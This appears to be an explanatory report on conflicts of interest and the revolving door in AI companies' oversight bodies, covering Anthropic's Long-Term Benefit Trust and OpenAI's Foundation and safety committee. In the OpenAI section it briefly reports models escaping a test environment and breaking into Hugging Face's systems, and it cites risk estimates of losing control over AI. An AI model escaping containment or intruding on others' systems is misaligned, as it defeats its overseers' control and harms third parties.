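# Conflicts of interest and the revolving door in the oversight bodies of AI companies

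## What conflicts of interest and the revolving door mean for an AI company's overseers

Several advanced AI companies answer in part to an oversight body whose task is to hold the company to a purpose other than profit. This body may be a trust, a nonprofit parent, a board committee or an outside panel. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a trust that elects some of its directors, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a nonprofit parent. Members of these bodies are supposed to base their decisions on that purpose. They have a conflict of interest when something else they care about, such as money, a career or an old loyalty, could distort their judgement. A common source of conflicts is the revolving door, the movement of people between an overseer and the organisation it oversees.

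### Boards, public benefit corporations and the bodies above them

A company's board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Stockholders usually elect the directors. Most of the law that matters here comes from Delaware, the US state where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated. In a conventional Delaware company, directors may consider employees, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

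Section 365 of the Delaware Code, *Duties of directors* (2024), requires directors of a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and no court there had ruled on these directors' duties until 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). The case concerned a sale of control, in which directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not pursue price to the exclusion of the public benefit and the people affected, according to Law360's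 *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

So the form allows directors to put safety ahead of returns but does little to make them do so. The statute sets no weights for the three interests, and under the 2018 edition of the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors*, a director owes no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the stated public benefit. Two boards could balance the interests very differently and both stay within the law. The balance therefore depends heavily on who chooses the directors, and the oversight bodies have a role in that choice.

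One way to take that choice partly out of investors' hands is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has no human beneficiary; its trustees use the property, which may be shares that carry votes, to advance a stated purpose. Since a purpose cannot go to court, somebody else needs the right to enforce the trust. At Anthropic this right belongs to the company and to groups of stockholders with a large enough and old enough stake, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. (All three advised Anthropic on the design as outside counsel.)

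A nonprofit parent is a separate organisation with its own board and no owners to receive its profits. It controls the company through shares or a right to appoint directors. It can have a conflict of interest as an institution. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), gives the example of a university that evaluates a medicine while earning income from its sale. A nonprofit whose wealth consists largely of shares in the company it oversees has a similar conflict. An advisory panel has no shares and no vote over directors. It can study questions and make recommendations, but the company can ignore them unless it has bound itself in advance to follow them.

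### What counts as a conflict of interest

Many writers on medicine use a definition of conflict of interest that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. In the wording that Rodwin quotes, a conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is whatever the person's professional duties require them to put first, such as the patient's health for a doctor or the purpose of the trust for a trustee of an AI company. The secondary interest, such as wanting to be paid or wanting a better job, is usually legitimate and may even be desirable. Thompson was concerned with how much weight it has in a decision relative to the primary interest.

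In 1982, the philosopher Michael Davis analysed conflicts of interest by starting from the relationship rather than the interests. Someone has a conflict if they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgement on another's behalf and they have a special interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. In his *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, Davis explains that the interest interferes by making the person less likely to judge correctly than they otherwise would be. On this account, a clerk who only counts votes has no conflict, however much they care about the result, because the job requires no judgement.

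Neither definition requires that anything has gone wrong. An Institute of Medicine committee on which Thompson served made this plainer when it rewrote his definition for the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009). It defined a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, whether or not the person is actually influenced. The committee left motives out because outsiders can rarely establish why someone decided as they did, and a serious attempt to find out would be intrusive and slow. It also rejected the argument that people should judge the decision and ignore the interests behind it, since those affected often cannot assess a decision, or can do so only after the damage is done.

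Rodwin, a legal scholar, thinks Thompson's vocabulary is too soft. Lawyers describe a conflict between an obligation and either self-interest or a divided loyalty that encourages a breach of it. Rodwin argues that calling both sides "interests" makes a duty look like one preference among several, and that asking whether an influence is "undue" invites an inquiry the law does not need. The committee's reference to risk partly addresses his objection to "undue". For a trustee, the two accounts mostly agree, because the trust's documents state the duty and so determine the primary interest. Rodwin's distinction between self-interest and divided loyalty is still useful, since people who move between organisations can have both.

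Policies often distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts. The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in the guidelines for public officials of the OECD (2003), draws the lines as follows:

- An actual conflict exists when an official has private interests that could improperly influence the performance of their duties.
- A potential conflict exists when an official's private interests would come into conflict with their duties if they took on certain responsibilities in future.
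- An apparent conflict exists when private interests seem able to influence the official improperly but in fact cannot.

Once an official puts the private interest first, the guidelines call it misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption rather than a conflict of interest. "Actual" here means that the risk is real, even if the official has not given in to it. The National Academies committee objected to contrasting "perceived" with "actual" conflicts because people then conclude that a conflict nobody has yet acted on is only an appearance. Davis writes that more information can clear up an appearance, whereas an actual conflict leaves three remedies: give up the interest, withdraw from the decision (recusal), or obtain the informed consent of the person on whose behalf one is judging.

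The third remedy, consent, hardly works for a purpose trust. A client can allow a lawyer to carry on despite a conflict, but a trustee who serves a purpose has no client to give that permission. The company could easily be asked, but it is the organisation the trustee oversees.

### The four directions of the revolving door

People can move in either direction between an AI company and its oversight body, and between that body and government. Government matters here because it regulates AI companies and buys from them. Each direction of movement creates a different secondary interest.

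| Direction | Example | Secondary interest |
|---|---|---|
| Company to overseer | A former executive becomes a trustee | Loyalty to old colleagues, a wish to see one's own past decisions vindicated, any shares kept |
| Overseer to company | A trustee takes a job or a board seat at the company | Pay and position that the company can grant or refuse |
| Government to overseer | A former security official becomes a trustee | Loyalty to the old department and a wish to remain welcome there |
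| Overseer to government | A trustee becomes a minister or regulator | Before the move, a wish to please whoever makes the appointment; afterwards, attachment to a company on which the official may have to rule |

Anyone can look up a former executive's ties to a company in a published biography, but the prospect of a future job there can influence a trustee before any move takes place, even if the job never comes. A list of people who moved between the company and its overseers will therefore miss some conflicts and include people whose judgement never wavered. The OECD guidelines treat negotiation as the critical moment, and an official who negotiates a future job while still in office is widely regarded as having a conflict. Organisations often respond with a cooling-off period, a fixed time during which someone who has left an oversight post may not work for the organisation they oversaw.

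Banning all movement between AI companies and the bodies that oversee them would deprive those bodies of expertise. Few people understand how companies build and sell advanced AI systems, and many of those who do have worked for one. The OECD's *Conflict of interest* says that movement in and out of the public sector transfers skills and knowledge, but that most member countries do not know whether they are adequately limiting the risks.

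### Independence, capture and shared outlook

Davis, in his *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, separates two ways in which a professional can fail. One is incompetence. The other is a lack of independence, which he describes as being subject to pressures, loyalties or commitments that make a competent person less likely to do the job as a competent person would. Independence in this sense covers a good deal more than money. A trustee who owns no shares and takes no part of the profits is financially disinterested, and may still be the chief executive's oldest friend. (Courts and stock exchanges apply narrower tests of their own to directors.)

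Independence describes a person facing a decision, while capture describes a whole body that regularly serves the interests of those it oversees. The OECD guidelines briefly mention the danger of a regulatory agency becoming "too closely aligned" with the businesses it supervises. Corruption is the abuse of an office for private gain, and it usually involves a specific act, such as taking a payment for a vote. A body can be captured without any such act. It may depend on the company for all its information, or the company may have picked members who were unlikely to object.

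That last possibility is hard to tell apart from an honestly shared outlook. Suppose a trustee believes that the world is safer with a careful company leading the field than with the same company two years behind. She will approve of many fast releases that the company also wants for commercial reasons. Rodwin would not call this a conflict of interest. He warns that if beliefs and intellectual commitments count, every source of bias becomes a conflict and the term is no longer useful. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, wants a definition that covers threats to good judgement in the broadest terms. The narrower usage seems better for overseers, mainly because the remedies differ. A trustee can give up shares or withdraw from one vote, but she cannot sensibly withdraw from every question on which she has a view about AI. If a body's members all think alike,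 the problem is in how they were selected.

An overseer who shares a company's outlook can make the same decisions as a captured one for years. As long as the company's interest and its stated purpose favor the same decisions, the overseer's agreement with the company doesn't show which is the case. The two can be told apart when a decision would require the company to give something up for its purpose.

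### An invented trustee

A trustee might hold no shares in the company but hope to run its policy department one day, a job the chief executive would have a say in filling. She and her fellow trustees might then have to vote on whether to re-elect a director whom the chief executive dislikes for repeatedly asking to delay product releases.

She has a conflict of interest even though she is financially disinterested. Her primary interest is to choose directors who serve the purpose, and her secondary interest is the job. Her situation also meets Davis's two conditions, since the trust relies on her judgement and her hope of getting the job tends to interfere with it. That hope counts even on Rodwin's stricter view, because he lists employment among the rewards that make up self-interest. In the OECD's terms, the conflict was potential until it became actual when the director's seat came up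 for a vote.

The National Academies committee's criteria help to judge how serious this conflict is. They cover the value of the secondary interest, the length and depth of the relationship, and the person's discretion, as well as the importance of the primary interest, how far the consequences reach, and to whom the person is accountable. A senior post at a leading AI company may be worth far more than a trustee's present income. Trustees have wide discretion in choosing a director, with no formula to check the result against, and if they publish no reasons, hardly anyone outside can review the choice. The conflict is severe by most of those measures, even though no shares change hands.

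A trustee who hopes for a policy job has a conflict of interest even if she never mentions the hope. The review essay *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004) treats desire as essential to a conflict in cases of divided loyalty. On its account, a person wholly indifferent to a relative has only an apparent conflict when duty runs against that relative's interests. By the same reasoning, a trustee who would never take the policy job has at most an apparent conflict, whatever people assume about her ambitions. But if only the trustee knows that she wants the job, nobody else can ask her to withdraw from a vote because of it. A cooling-off period helps because it makes the job unavailable to every trustee for a time, so no one has to guess which of them wants it.

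*If the company has offered her the job*, her interest is larger and more certain, and she has something definite to disclose. An offer that doesn't depend on her vote still creates a conflict, and she should stay out of the vote or turn the offer down. If she has already accepted it, she also has a divided loyalty, because she is a trustee who is about to become the company's employee. An offer that depends on her vote is a bribe offer. Davis, quoted in the same review essay, says that a bribe offer can create a conflict of interest, while a bribe itself generally creates something more serious, which is at least disloyalty and at worst a crime.

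Withdrawing from the vote creates its own problems on a small body. If one of five trustees withdraws, the other four can tie. Her colleagues will also know why she withdrew, and Davis points out that this can bias them toward her interest or against it.

*If she votes to keep the director anyway*, she still had a conflict, but she did not put her own interest first. The vote is some evidence of independence, since she acted against her own prospects and the National Academies committee allows past behaviour to count. It is not proof, because Davis describes people who "bend over backward to be fair" and so misjudge in the opposite direction. Perhaps the chief executive was right that the director was poor at the job, and the trustee voted to keep him to prove her independence to herself and others. Her vote would then harm the purpose, even though it looked courageous. She could not settle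 the matter by examining her conscience, because on Davis's account a person with a conflict cannot know whose interest they will in fact serve.

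## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is composed

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. Its members own no shares in the company and help decide who sits on its board. They serve one-year terms, receive a fixed fee, and choose new members in consultation with the company. Most of these rules date from 2023, but the size of the fee and some details of the selection process come from the papers Anthropic filed in October and November 2026 for its initial public offering.

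### Selection, terms and pay

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. In its announcement of the Trust, Anthropic described a year-long search for people with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. Since then, the trustees have chosen new members. Morley and colleagues compare this to the way directors of a nonprofit hospital choose new directors.

The sitting trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Before voting on a candidate, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, consider their views, and give advance notice to the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites Anthropic's final prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling them shares, as the source for the notice and the majority vote. A new trustee serves for one year, and the trustees can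 renew the term any number of times.

Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair receives $25,000 more, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The rules bar trustees from buying or holding Anthropic shares, and their pay cannot depend on the company's profits or on anything the company does. Under a policy Anthropic adopted in September 2026, directors who are not employees will receive $425,000 a year, $325,000 of it in shares.

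Anthropic also funds the Trust itself, and paid it $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. At the rates above, five trustees would cost about $1.5 million over nine months, so most of the money must be for something else. If the rest pays for staff and outside advisers, the trustees depend less on the company to explain its technology.

An earlier forum essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, criticised Anthropic for not publishing the Trust's details. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, supplied some of them. It states that directors elected by the Trust will hold a majority of the authorised board seats, while the founders' company, Founder LLC, will have 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The trust agreement, which sets out the Trust's binding internal rules,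 was not public on 7 October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous author loops (2026). Until the filing, outsiders knew those rules mostly from summaries by the company and its lawyers.

### What consultation and yearly renewal mean for independence

After consulting the chief executive, the trustees can still appoint somebody he opposes. But the people whom the Trust oversees learn about a candidate before the vote and can argue against the appointment.

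The advance notice of new trustees to the nominating committee has a similar effect, because Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee, but an executive may sit on Anthropic's because the exchange exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic counts as one because the Trust elects most of its board, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains.

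Candidates talk to the executives too. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, said in Anthropic's announcement of his appointment as a trustee that his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and with the Trust had made clear that the company took AI's consequences seriously. Any sensible candidate would want those conversations before accepting, but they also let the executives form a view of someone who will later help judge how they run the company.

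Consultation probably has the most effect by discouraging trustees from proposing certain people. A trustee who expects the chief executive to object to a well-known critic of the company may suggest someone else to avoid the argument. The appointment can then be unanimous and friendly, and outsiders see only the name of the person appointed.

Still, there are decent reasons for the rule. The company may know about a candidate's ties to a competitor, and trustees who cannot work with the executives will learn little from them. Morley and colleagues write that the design aims for both independence and a close working relationship. The balance would be easier to judge if the trustees published how often directors had objected to a candidate and how the Trust responded.

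Another difficulty is that a majority of trustees can drop a colleague who disagrees too often by letting their one-year term run out. According to Morley and colleagues, the term is short so that trustees are re-evaluated often by their peers, and it does let the Trust part quickly with somebody who has stopped doing the work. But a trustee dropped for disagreeing would lose $400,000 a year, and the public would probably learn only that the term had ended. In January 2026, for instance, Anthropic (2026) reported that the founding trustees Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson had "concluded their terms". Nothing suggests that anyone pushed them out, and both praised the company as they left, but Anthropic could have used the same phrase if they had left over a quarrel.

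Trustees up for renewal face more pressure from other trustees than from the company, unless the company also has a say in renewals. The duty to consult covers "appointments of Trustees". If that includes reappointments, the chief executive can comment on every trustee every year.

Trustees can serve for years. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has served since June 2023, so the Trust must have renewed his term at least three times. A single, longer, non-renewable term would better protect a trustee who dissents, but it would also make a poor appointment harder to undo. That matters to Anthropic, which calls the Trust an experiment and wants room to correct it.

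### The trustees since 2023

Nine people have served as trustees.

| Trustee | Joined | Professional background on joining |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | June 2023 | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation; earlier managing director of GiveWell, which recommends charities |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute |
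| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | Chief executive and president of Evidence Action, a global health charity |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which does research on AI safety |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity that houses projects of the effective altruism movement |
| Richard Fontaine | 2025 | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security; earlier posts at the National Security Council and the State Department |
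| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former justice of the Supreme Court of California |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Economist at the Brookings Institution; chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 2006 to 2014 |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Physicist and former dean of science at Harvard; member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence |

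Of the five founding trustees, only Shah remains. Matheny and Christiano left first, and Bahl and Robinson followed in January 2026. Cuéllar left in August 2026, after about seven months, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the remaining vacancy to Cuéllar's departure. The seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

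Empty seats have been common. After the changes of January 2026, the Trust had three members until Bernanke arrived in July, and it fell back to three when Cuéllar left. If a majority of sitting trustees was enough to appoint a new one, as the prospectus now provides, Bernanke and Stubbs could each have been appointed by two people. Consultation also gives the chief executive more influence when the Trust is this small, since he would have to persuade only two trustees to stop an appointment.

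Shah will also be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from the Trust and will give money to philanthropic organisations. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its own shares into the fund. Shah will not own any of these shares, but the fund he helps manage will gain value when the company he oversees does.

The trustees' mix of professions has changed a good deal. Three of the five founding trustees ran charities, Matheny ran a research institute, and Christiano researched AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. In November 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, an economist and a physicist.

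Anthropic has explained each choice by pointing to an area that AI is about to change. Dario Amodei said at Fontaine's appointment that AI increasingly bears on national security, and that democracies need to lead in developing it responsibly. Shah said of Cuéllar's appointment that AI was becoming a factor in competition between states, and that governments were adopting it quickly. When Bernanke joined, Daniela Amodei said that AI might have the largest economic effects of any technology in modern history, and that his judgement would help the company anticipate them. For Stubbs, she cited AI's effect on how people do science, and praised his record of following the evidence against the prevailing view in his field.

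None of the four people appointed since 2023 made their career in AI safety. Cuéllar, who had co-led California's working group on the most advanced AI models, came closest, but he has left the Trust. In the October filing, Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it intends the trustees to have. But when it announced Bernanke's appointment, it listed the trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics.

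The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the Trust's composition in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluding that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Christiano's departure removed only one person, but he was the only founding trustee whose main work was AI safety, the field concerned with the risks that the Trust is supposed to worry about most.

How much trustees need technical knowledge depends on what they do. Their main power is to choose directors, and for that, experience of running institutions and judging people may be more useful. Bernanke, for example, led a central bank through a financial crisis. But in 2023, Anthropic's example of the Trust's work was making sure that the company's leaders have reason to evaluate new models carefully for catastrophic risks. If no trustee can tell a careful evaluation from a careless one, the trustees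 must ask an expert, and the most accessible experts work for Anthropic.

Appointing an AI safety researcher to the empty seat would partly fix this, but it might create a new conflict of interest if the researcher had worked for an AI company or hoped to. The Trust could instead use the money it receives to hire outside specialists. Either way, the trustees could consult someone who does not report to the executives they oversee.

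### The directors whom the Trust has chosen

The original plan gave the Trust one of five seats on Anthropic's board, then two, then three. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. Zinner reports that the board now has seven seats and that the Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, although one of the four requires additional approval.

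| Director | Joined the board | Main occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | 2024 | Co-founder of Confluent, a data software company |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | Chairman and co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Early 2026 | Former official in the Trump White House |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Chief executive of Novartis, the Swiss medicines company |

The Trust appointed Kreps and Hastings, according to Shah, and Narasimhan, according to Anthropic. The evidence for Liddell is the list that loops compiled, which shows him in one of the Trust's four seats in October 2026.

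Anthropic's list of its board still included Kreps when Liddell joined. By 7 October 2026 Kreps had left, and the list showed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan in the Trust's seats and the fourth seat vacant.

His departure makes it hard to say simply when the Trust's choices became a majority. The Trust gained the right to elect a majority in February 2026. Its choices could have made up a majority of the directors in office, four out of seven, in April 2026 at the earliest, and only if Kreps was still on the board when Narasimhan joined. In early October the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive breaks ties on the board, according to loops, so Dario Amodei would have won any vote that split the directors along those lines.

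The Trust could change that by filling its own vacancy. A delay of a few months is ordinary when a board looks for a director, but at Anthropic it leaves the Trust without its main protection against being outvoted, because the Trust loses its majority whenever one of its four seats is empty.

The trustees have mostly chosen experienced business leaders. According to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah said they appointed Hastings for his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's social challenges. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity, and had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. In recommending Narasimhan, Daniela Amodei said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience seems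 relevant to a company that must decide when a product is safe enough to release.

Hastings is now the lead independent director. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so it has no AI safety researcher either. Narasimhan also chairs the committee that oversees executive pay.

Unlike the trustees who choose them, these directors will have a financial interest in the company. From the 2027 annual meeting, the new pay policy gives directors who are not employees most of their pay in shares. In its 2023 announcement of the Trust, Anthropic described such payments as one of the usual ways of aligning directors with stockholders' financial interests, and presented the Trust as a counterweight to such incentives. Whether the Trust works that way depends on how willing the trustees are to replace a director who gives too much weight to the share price.

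### What trustees are told and asked

According to Anthropic, trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effects on society. The company wanted them to concentrate on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether its security could withstand an attack by a state. It did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

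The 2023 arrangements gave the trustees two ways to get information. Anthropic must tell the Trust in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. The trustees may also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some circumstances, for example to protect customers' confidential information or when a request would take clearly unreasonable effort relative to its benefit to the Trust.

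Advance notice gives the trustees time to object, but it doesn't by itself let them stop anything. Their right to request information is broader, but they have to know what to request. A trustee who has worked on AI safety might ask for the raw results of a test in which a model behaved oddly. A trustee without that experience might never hear about the test unless a member of staff mentioned it.

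Companies can also commit in their published safety policies to consult an oversight body before particular decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic received the highest score, at only 34%. Most of the companies used vague language about major steps such as pausing development, and the researchers found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. When that is unclear, an adviser cannot be sure of reaching the right person in time.

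Trustees can advise on the company's own work. Anthropic expects Bernanke to contribute to its research on how AI is changing jobs and the economy, and to other areas. Asking for his help is reasonable, but if that research later understated job losses from AI, he would have to judge, as a trustee, a project he had advised on.

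## How oversight bodies are composed at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's oversight body includes two AI safety researchers, while Anthropic's Trust has none. One of the two, Paul Christiano, was a founding trustee at Anthropic. But most members of OpenAI's oversight body also sit on the company's board, and no Anthropic trustee sits on Anthropic's board. Google DeepMind relies on committees of its own executives. Meta funds an outside board that rules on Facebook and Instagram posts but has no say over how Meta builds AI.

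### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The campaign coalition Not For Private Gain adds that only the Foundation can appoint these directors, but that it is not the only party that can remove them.

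The Foundation has no stockholders, so its directors choose new directors, much as Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a director and can vote on these choices. Anthropic's trustees must consult the company's chief executive about a candidate, but he has no vote.

| Foundation director | Joined | Main occupation or background | Role on the Group's board |
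|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | 2023 | Runs Sierra, an AI start-up; former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Rejoined 2024 | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 2024 | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |
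| Paul Nakasone | 2024 | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
| Zico Kolter | 2024 | Head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | Non-voting observer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 2025 | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | Director |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder and chief executive of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank | Director |
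| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chief executive of BNY, a US financial services company | Director |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI safety researcher; adviser at a US government AI centre | Non-voting observer |

Nine of the eleven directors sit on both boards. Altman and D'Angelo are the only current directors who were on the board when it removed Altman in November 2023.

OpenAI's most recent appointees, two banking CEOs and Christiano, bring different kinds of expertise. The CEOs joined while the company was considering a stock market listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Both run companies that are OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation praised their experience of leading global institutions and said they would also strengthen its philanthropic work. Christiano joined seven weeks later and sits only on the Foundation's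 board. State attorneys general had required, as one condition of the restructuring, that at least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board within a year, according to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025). Kolter was the first and Christiano is the second.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation does most of its safety oversight through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require the company to reduce a risk or hold back a release. Kolter, its chair, has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay.

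When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, four directors led it: Taylor, as chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. Five OpenAI employees also had seats. Altman was thus helping to oversee safety decisions for which he was responsible as chief executive. Nakasone joined in June, and in August OpenAI added Kolter, who studies how to make AI models robust and safe. Altman left in September, which Fortune (2024) took to be a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. Taylor and the employees left too, leaving Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.

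Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee now belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on the company's board, though other members may. If all the 2024 members have stayed, Christiano's arrival brings the committee to five, three of whom are also directors of the company. Kolter and Christiano would need one of those three to vote with them to win a vote.

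Christiano is an unusual overseer for a company to accept. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the AI industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also asked outsiders to judge every AI developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

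That makes it hard to argue that OpenAI picked only people whose views it finds comfortable. He will also know which test results to ask for, an advantage that Anthropic's current trustees largely lack. But he is one of eleven directors, and the work is part-time.

It is unclear who does the committee's research between meetings. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence in September that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants and run its operations. The Foundation began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had named nobody by the middle of the year, according to Inside Philanthropy. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in a lawsuit that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

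OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. OpenAI Group therefore supplies the people who would help oversee the company. The agreement that governs this support is not public.

### When the nonprofit has to judge the company

A person who sits on both boards owes duties to two organisations. As a Foundation director, Desmond-Hellmann must put first the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most work) benefits all of humanity. As a Group director, she must ordinarily weigh stockholders' returns as well. Suppose the Group's board approves a lucrative contract that fits poorly with the mission. The Foundation can replace the directors responsible, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the Group's board and would be reviewing that board's decision. Those who voted for the contract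 would have their reputations to defend, and even those who voted against it would be deciding whether to dismiss colleagues.

Recusal, the usual remedy, does not work here. If all nine withdrew whenever the Foundation had to judge the company, only Kolter and Christiano would be left to decide.

The conflict is narrower on safety, at least on paper. When a decision concerns safety or security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, so their two duties don't conflict. Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important condition of the restructuring. But OpenAI has not said publicly how it decides what counts as a safety or security issue, and the people deciding will mostly be directors with both duties. Delaying a release because a model has failed a security test clearly counts. Deciding how much computing power to give safety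 researchers could count too, or it could be an ordinary budget decision in which returns matter.

Even where the law gives these directors a single duty, they may find it awkward to criticise what they supervised. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. If the three longer-serving members are still on the committee, most of its members also sit on the board of the company whose conduct they are examining.

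The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* calls the overlap a structural conflict of interest and says that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The conditions include yearly training on directors' duties to each organisation, delivered by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. This training can help directors notice a conflict but doesn't remove it, because they still hold both positions.

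OpenAI justifies the overlap as a way to advance its mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This has some merit, because a parent board that meets separately may learn about a risky decision only after the company has made it. Anthropic's trustees depend on advance notice and on knowing what to request, while OpenAI's dual directors attend the company's board meetings. They can also vote on a decision themselves, so they don't need to threaten anyone with removal to change it. Separate boards can also fall into a dispute in which each claims to speak for the mission, leaving the company waiting for a decision.

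The need to share information is a weaker argument for overlapping boards than the need for control, because Foundation directors can learn about the Group's work without voting on its board. Kolter and Christiano already attend the Group's meetings as observers. If four more Foundation directors did the same, six of the eleven would have no duty to the Group, and five would still vote on both boards. The Foundation would keep most of the knowledge and much of the direct control, and a majority of its board could judge the Group's decisions without having taken part in them. This would cause some fragmentation, but the Foundation adds little oversight if it never disagrees with the Group.

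Separate directors would not remove the Foundation's own conflict of interest. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held about 26% of the Group, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a 1% fall in the Group's value would cost the Foundation about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned in March to spend over the next year. Even a director who cares only about curing diseases through the Foundation's grants would therefore have a reason to dislike a delay that lowered the Group's value.

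### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no trust or nonprofit above it. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its stockholder votes.

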